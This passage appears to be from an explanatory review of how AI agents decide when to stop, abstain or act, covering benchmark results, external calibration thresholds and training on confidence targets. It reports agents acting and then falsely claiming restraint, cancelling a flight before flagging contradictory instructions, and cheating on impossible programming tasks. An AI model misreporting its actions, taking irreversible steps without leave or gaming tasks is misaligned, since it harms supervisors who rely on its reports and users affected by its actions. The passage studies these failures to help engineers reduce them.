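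The models showed little sign of acting more cautiously when the stakes were higher. On average they held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks where acting would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only asked for a report. When the reason to stop emerged during a task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned that information to the agent. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back, which could mislead a supervisor who read only the final message.

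*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that only 26 treated safe stopping as an outcome in its own right. It also cites a benchmark of impossible programming tasks, where giving agents a way to abort cut cheating from 54% to 9%. As with Moon's extra line, agents used the fallback far more often when the instructions clearly offered it. Neither result shows that they would use it more when errors had worse consequences.

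### Matching the remedy to the fault

To find out whether poor estimates are the problem, an engineer can supply the true accuracy and see whether the decisions improve. If they do, the engineer can improve the agent's estimates by comparing its confidence with its results on labelled cases. Moon tried this by asking each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct. Moon used the probability of a "yes" as a confidence score and recalibrated it against known answers. An ordinary program then compared the recalibrated score with the threshold.

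At a threshold of 50%, this external system answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. The models told to reply "I abstain" answered only 7%, and the external system scored higher with all 12 versions. At a threshold of 75%, the difference was too small to be conclusive. The system's performance also depended on the questions used for calibration. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the system did worse at the 75% threshold than never answering. In a separate test with one of the models, 100 labelled questions were too few for the system to beat never answering at 75%, but 200 were enough.

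If an agent still decides badly when it has the true accuracy, it is handling costs badly. Moon's external program avoids this problem by making the comparison itself, so a higher threshold can never lead to more answers. Reasoning and fine-tuning on worked calculations also helped the models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests. Training with a fixed penalty teaches a model only one trade-off, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes, so a change in the cost of errors generally means retraining.

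Training on several thresholds doesn't fully solve this. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, as it should. But when the prompt also asked for replies of a few words, it answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from about 5%. Engineers who rely on a model's training to make it abstain should therefore test it with many different prompts. A threshold applied by a separate program doesn't depend on how the model interprets the instruction.

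None of these remedies helps if the stated costs are wrong. Suppose an error really costs 20 times as much as asking, but the instructions give a ratio of 4. A well-calibrated agent that follows them will act at 80% confidence, where the expected cost of acting is four times the cost of asking. A test that scored the agent against the stated ratio would mark that decision as correct. The people who set the ratio have to check it against records of actual losses, including losses to outsiders, and revise the cost of asking when reviewers are busy.
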